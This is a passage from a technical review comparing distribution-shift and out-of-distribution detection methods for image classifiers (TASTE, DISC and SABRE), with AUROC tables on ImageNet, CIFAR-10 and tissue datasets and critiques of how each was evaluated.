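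Kozyra and Reinert trained neither the classifier nor the diffusion model on outliers, so in that sense every kind of shift was held out. But they chose the diffusion model's noise level empirically, and they don't report setting aside any kind of shift until the design was final. Their closest equivalent to such a test uses photographs of factory defects, where TASTE reached an AUROC of 65.3% for whole images. At locating the damaged pixels, it scored 86.8% on textures such as fabric but only 61.2% on objects. The diffusion model they list for this test was trained on celebrity faces, which may have lowered these scores.

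Because of its aim, TASTE can also miss some new classes. A new class can differ from the known ones in features that the classifier never learned to use, as when a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks couldn't tell dogs from cats. TASTE may then give no warning, although the classifier's answer is certain to be wrong.

### Many measurements along a diffusion path

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* presents DISC, a method that tries to detect a shift and identify which kind has occurred. A single score can't reliably identify the kind of shift. In the toy example, a new sign at (4, 0) and a new camera at (0, 4) both have a squared distance of 16, but their coordinates are easy to tell apart.

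1. Add noise to the image at 10 or 20 levels, and have a diffusion model trained on normal images remove it each time.
2. At each level, compare the noisy and cleaned images by several measures, including squared pixel error, local structure, texture, and the distance between their features in another network.
3. Join all the results into one long list of numbers.
4. To detect shifts, fit an isolation forest to the lists from normal images. This method splits the data at random and flags lists that take few splits to isolate.
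5. To identify shifts, train a small network on labelled examples of each one, or group the lists into clusters without labels.

The table shows the AUROC in per cent with ImageNet as the normal data. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that show known classes but that standard classifiers misclassify.

| Shifted images | DISC | Texture only | Pixel error only | Mahalanobis | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
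| Corrupted | 55.7 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
| Flipped | 50.7 | 49.4 | 50.5 | 48.2 | 56.4 |
| Partly blacked out | 76.7 | 89.8 | 48.2 | 71.8 | 51.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 60.7 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 47.5 | 59.2 |
| ImageNet-O | 65.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 | 67.1 | 56.1 |
| Butterflies | 93.9 | 63.8 | 98.3 | 86.7 | 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.1 | 95.6 | 55.8 | 75.1 | 15.4 |
| MNIST digits | 98.9 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 64.3 | 82.6 |
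| Average | 72.8 | 71.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 50.6 |

DISC has the best average, and it doesn't fail as badly as pixel error does on blacked-out images or texture does on butterflies. But it scores 13 points lower than texture alone on blacked-out images and 15 points lower on CIFAR-10. This looks like the same loss from covering several kinds of shift as in the toy calculation. On corrupted images, none of the five columns is much better than chance.

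DISC's lead over the ordinary detectors may be overstated. The experiments used ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, far smaller than the images a standard ResNet-50 is trained on, so even the normal images may have been unlike the training images of the classifier behind the Mahalanobis and energy scores. In BROAD, energy did far better on corrupted images with a ResNet-50, although BROAD's corruptions were all severe and the ones here had no fixed severity. On CIFAR-10, where the images kept their usual size, DISC averaged 82.6% and Mahalanobis 84.2%.

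The most informative comparison for identifying the shift is with a list of all the ordinary detectors' scores, because that list also contains many numbers per image. The table gives the percentage of images assigned to the right dataset.

| Normal data | Method | DISC | All ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Network trained on labels | 62.0 | 33.7 |
| ImageNet | Clusters | 47.8 | 23.4 |
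| CIFAR-10 | Network trained on labels | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clusters | 51.2 | 49.1 |

DISC has a clear advantage on ImageNet but almost none on CIFAR-10, where several ordinary scores together are nearly as informative. Repeating the measurements at many noise levels helped only moderately. On ImageNet, the trained network identified 60.6% of images using all levels and 56.8% using the best single level.

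No kind of shift was held out from this second task. The network was trained on examples from the same datasets it later had to recognise, and the clustering method was given the correct number of datasets in advance. The experiment tested only how well images could be matched to their datasets, so it can't show whether an unfamiliar fault, such as a cracked lens, would be grouped with the camera faults or with the new classes. Detection is a cleaner test because the isolation forest used only normal images. But the choice of measures still favours some shifts over others, and the team recommends choosing measures to suit the shifts that matter in each application.

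### SABRE: choosing a detector on the spot

In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) keep nine detectors and decide which to trust once the system is in its new setting. They first benchmark the nine on features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions.

MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance and MCM are familiar detectors, or nearly so. MCM applies a softmax to the similarities between an image and the names of the known classes. QPM averages such similarities over several wordings and also compares the names with an automatic caption. The team's own four detectors (SMAP, RCAP, MMCA and GMAP) combine a distance in feature space with a measure of how poorly the caption fits the known classes.

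For natural images, the known classes are 100 ImageNet classes, and the outliers come from iNaturalist, Textures and two collections of scenes, Places and SUN. For tissue, the detectors must separate five known types from three others, including mucus. NCT-CRC and CRC-VAL both contain bowel tissue, but the CRC-VAL images come from other patients and differ in scanner and stain. GCHTID contains stomach tissue. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

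| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | NCT-CRC | CRC-VAL | GCHTID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 29.9 | 34.9 | 40.5 |
| Energy | 98.5 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 43.6 | 67.7 | 51.4 |
| MCM | 97.7 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 31.2 | 37.2 | 39.9 |
| QPM | 88.3 | 91.9 | 92.7 | 84.5 | 46.0 | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.1 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 79.6 | 70.8 | 53.5 |
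| SMAP | 92.9 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 93.9 | 78.1 | 68.0 | 54.2 |
| RCAP | 93.0 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 94.0 | 77.0 | 68.9 | 53.3 |
| MMCA | 91.9 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 53.8 |
| GMAP | 92.5 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 78.8 | 70.5 | 53.5 |

On natural images, every detector scores at least 84.5%. On NCT-CRC, four of the nine fall below 50% and usually rate known tissue as more unusual than the outliers. MCM, one of the four, scores 97.7% on iNaturalist but 31.2% on NCT-CRC. The other five, which use distances in feature space, stay above 75%.

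Wisell and Sekeh conclude that no fixed choice of detector is safe. That conclusion is too strong for this encoder, because Mahalanobis distance is never reversed. It trails the best detector by at most 5.4 points on natural images and by less than one point on tissue. Results from other encoders on stomach tissue support their conclusion better. With BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images, energy scored 75.6% there and Mahalanobis distance scored 59.2%.

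#### Why averaging fails

Averaging all nine detectors is risky because a reversed detector can cancel a sound one. Suppose two independent scores both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal images, and outliers raise one by 2 and lower the other by 2. Their AUROCs are 92% and 8%, and the AUROC of their average is 50%. On NCT-CRC, the plain average of the nine detectors scored 68.6%, while the best single detector scored 79.9%.

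SABRE therefore weights each detector by its AUROC, A, on a small labelled sample from the new setting:

w = max(0, 2A − 1)

A detector with an AUROC of 0.74 gets a weight of 0.48, and one at or below 0.5 gets a weight of zero. This discards some information, since reversing MSP's ranking on NCT-CRC would have given an AUROC of about 0.7. But reversing it would be a poor choice if the next batch of outliers didn't show the same pattern.

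Three language-model agents run the system. One chooses up to three detectors for each image, another summarises the evidence so far, and the third manages the weights and keeps notes on past mistakes. The table shows the results on NCT-CRC.

| Method | AUROC | Detectors run per image |
|---|---|---|
| Agents without weights | 51.8 | 2.6 |
| Agents with weights | 76.3 | 2.6 |
| Random choice with the same weights | 76.6 | 2.3 |
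| All nine with weights | 78.7 | 9 |
| Best single detector | 79.9 | 1 |

Random choice did as well as the agents, so the improvement came from the labelled sample. The sample can be small, since SABRE scored 78.1% with only 50 labelled images. Using only the detector that did best on the labelled sample would probably have worked about as well, because Mahalanobis and SMAP shared the highest weight and both did well in the benchmark. On stomach tissue, where every detector was close to chance, SABRE scored 51.4%.

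SABRE was given more information about the test outliers than the other two methods were. Its labelled sample includes outliers from the same setting and tissue types as the test, whereas BROAD's mixture of scores used only normal images. The outliers are also always new classes. In CRC-VAL, the scanner and stain change for known and new tissue alike, so the test measures whether SABRE can still find new tissue after such a change, not whether it can detect the change. A laboratory that wanted warnings about a faulty scanner would also need labelled examples of that fault, and the weights that work for new tissue might not work for the fault.
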